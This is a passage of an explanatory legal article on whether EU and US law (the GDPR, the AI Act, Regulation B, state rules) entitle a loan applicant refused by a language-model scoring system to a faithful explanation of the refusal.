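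This exemption is hard to apply to a system built on a language model. The lender might replace the model or rewrite the scoring criteria, and the model's provider might update it without changing its name. Any of these changes could alter many applicants' scores, but Article 111(2) doesn't specify which would count as a significant change in design.

The postponement is partly due to missing technical standards, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Two of the standards in preparation matter most for logs. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems in general. The European prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and is intended to support the AI Act. Zhao reports that both were in their final stages by late September 2026.

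Following a standard is voluntary. But once the Commission has cited a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The international standard does not create this presumption on its own.

### What the GDPR entitles an applicant to know

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives some applicants a right to reasons. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information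 about the logic involved".

The loan officer's role affects whether these rights apply. If she assesses the file herself and is free to overturn the recommendation, the refusal isn't based solely on automated processing. But in the review event described earlier, the officer opened no documents and changed nothing. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a lender can't avoid Article 22 through token human involvement, so the log could be used as evidence against the lender.

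In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score, and a bank had then refused a loan. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the agency could have avoided Article 22. The loan example differs because the lender both produces the score and makes the decision. Still, the Court's reasoning suggests that an officer's routine confirmation wouldn't take the score of 62 outside Article 22.

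The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, explains what the person must then be told. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was wrong, because it showed her as having very good credit, whereas the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

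The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It gave several indications of what this means:

- She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how it used them.
- The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
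- The company can't avoid the duty by pointing out that its processing is complicated.
- A national court may accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.
- If the actual assessment differed from the one the company described, it must explain how it reached the actual result.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended disclosing much more, including the formula, the value the customer received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's own, so that she could check the information. The Court's answer doesn't require such a list, so she is entitled to a true explanation but not necessarily to the means of verifying it herself.

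Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must submit the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if an explanation would reveal other people's personal data. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret, because EU law requires access to be decided case by case.

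In the loan case, the lender might therefore have to show an authority its prompt template and weights, even if the applicant never sees them. The authority could then ask for tests that the applicant could not run herself. But it would have little to test if the lender never stored the finished prompt.

### Whether an unfaithful reason satisfies the GDPR

An unfaithful reason doesn't meet the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because the explanation must describe what the company actually did. Suppose Article 22 applies and the model marked the applicant down because of her address. A letter that gives only her debt ratio as the reason would be inadequate, even if the ratio is correct and would have justified a refusal.

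It is less clear what a faithful explanation of a language model's score should contain. The lender can list the data in the prompt and explain the criteria, the weights and the threshold. But it can't state the principle by which the model turned the documents into a 55 for repayment capacity, and there may not be a simple one. The Court ruled out complexity as an excuse, so the lender probably has to explain more than the arithmetic. The judgment doesn't mention language models or explain how a company should describe a step it doesn't understand.

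The lender could follow the Court's suggestion and tell the applicant how different data could have affected the decision. In the invented test described earlier, lowering the debt ratio from 43% to 30% raised approvals from 16% to 82% of runs. This would fit in one sentence and be more useful to her than the phrase in the reason field. The judgment leaves the national court to decide whether such information is enough, and does not specify how many runs should support it.

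Even this explanation wouldn't show any effect of her address. Since the model read the address, the lender should at least list it among the data used. It is unsettled whether the lender must also test the address's effect.

An applicant would also find it hard to prove that a reason was unfaithful. The customer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* could point to an obvious contradiction, because the company described her credit as very good after she had been refused. But a letter that cites a debt ratio of 43% is consistent with a refusal. If the address shifts approval rates by only a few percentage points, the applicant would need access to thousands of decisions, or to the system itself, to detect the effect.

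The lender can look for such effects, and the Omnibus makes it easier to use sensitive data, such as religion or ethnicity, to do so. It adds Article 4a to the AI Act, which lets providers and deployers process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct certain kinds of bias. One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work, so a lender that can test its model with invented applicants may not be allowed to use real applicants' religions. The article doesn't require deployers such as the lender to test for bias.

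The EU may also change the GDPR. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission's wider legislative package proposes amendments that were still under negotiation.

### The AI Act's own right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that people make with the help of high-risk AI systems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person affected by such a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure systems. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

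The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act would help a refused loan applicant if the loan officer's review were thorough enough to take the refusal outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, published a commentary arguing that the article may have limited practical effect because it remains secondary to the GDPR. But in decisions with real human involvement, it could cover people whom the GDPR's right to an explanation doesn't.

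The start date for Article 86 is less clear, but on a plain reading the right already applies. The AI Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, the date that the Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) had given for Article 86. The Omnibus postponed parts of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

A lender could make two arguments against this. The first is that Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules, now postponed to December 2027, take effect. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The second is that, under Article 111(2), "this Regulation", and not just Chapter III, applies to older high-risk systems only after a significant design change. That wording seems to cover Article 86 too and gives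 the lender the stronger defence. The amended provisions on dates don't mention Article 86, so a court may have to settle the matter.

Even if the right applies today, supervision is incomplete. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that only a few EU countries had notified the Commission of their contact points for supervising the act, and that the Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still in draft.

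An unfaithful reason might come closer to satisfying Article 86 than to satisfying the GDPR. The lender could truthfully describe the system's role by saying that the model scored four criteria, code compared the total with 65 and an officer confirmed the refusal. It could then give the debt ratio as the main element of the decision. Article 86 doesn't contain the phrase "actually applied", and an address that had only a small effect might not count as a main element.

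But it is hard to see how a false account could be "meaningful", and the Court has read the same word in the GDPR as setting a high standard. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If courts agree, a reason that leads the applicant to contest the wrong fact wouldn't be enough.

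A separate EU law, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, will soon matter more for many ordinary loans. EU countries must apply it from November 20, 2026. It gives borrowers the right to request human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, when a credit assessment involves automated processing. The right applies even if the assessment is only partly automated, so the loan officer's role wouldn't remove it.

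### Principal reasons in US credit law

American credit law requires reasons whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, such as "Total score of 62, below the threshold of 65", is not enough.

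The regulation's official commentary comes close to requiring faithfulness. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Debt-to-income ratio of 43%" is therefore specific enough, but it is lawful only if the ratio was among the principal reasons.

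If the address was the main reason for the low scores, a letter that cites only the debt ratio breaks this rule. Using the address may also raise a question of discrimination, because neighbourhood can be a proxy for race. If the address took only 3 points off the total, it is less clear that the letter breaks the rule, which covers only principal reasons. The applicant would have reached 65 without that deduction, but she lost far more points for other reasons.

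The letter could be deficient even if the address had no effect, because the applicant also lost points on her credit history and the reason field doesn't mention it. For scorecards, the commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those at or just above the passing score. With the invented averages used earlier, the main reason was credit history rather than repayment capacity. A lender that copies the reason field into its letter without checking the breakdown scores may therefore omit a principal reason, a mistake that computed reason codes avoid.

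It is also unclear which part of the commentary applies to a language model. Regulation B reserves the term "credit scoring system" for statistically sound systems derived from data on borrowers, and treats every other method as judgmental. A model that assigns scores from written instructions may well count as judgmental. For judgmental systems, the reasons must relate to factors that the person making the decision actually reviewed, a requirement evidently written with a human underwriter in mind. The loan officer saw only the total, the recommendation and the stated reason, so she did not review the debts or the credit history in any normal sense.

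In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender can't use a model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular in 2023, the bureau warned lenders against choosing the nearest phrase from a sample list when it doesn't reflect the real reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the status of both circulars before citing them. The duty to give accurate principal reasons comes from Regulation B and doesn't depend on either circular.

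### State and city rules

American states and cities have added their own rules, many of them aimed at hiring. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and notify candidates. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to disclose certain uses of AI in employment decisions. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, eight times the AI Act's minimum. None of these duties requires an employer to tell candidates what caused their scores.

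Under California's privacy regulations, from January 1, 2027, businesses that use automated technology to make certain significant decisions must explain, on request, the logic the technology used to process a person's information and how they used the output. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a token review by a manager wouldn't exempt an employer. Much of the data in an ordinary loan file is outside California's privacy law because a federal financial privacy law covers it. A rejected job candidate would therefore be more likely to benefit than a loan applicant.

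Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required firms to disclose the principal reasons for an adverse decision and how far an AI system contributed to it. Legislators postponed it in 2025, so firms there should work from the current text rather than the original. Disclosing the system's contribution would be hard for a lender like the one in the loan case, because its log records that the officer confirmed the recommendation but not whether she would have refused the loan without it.
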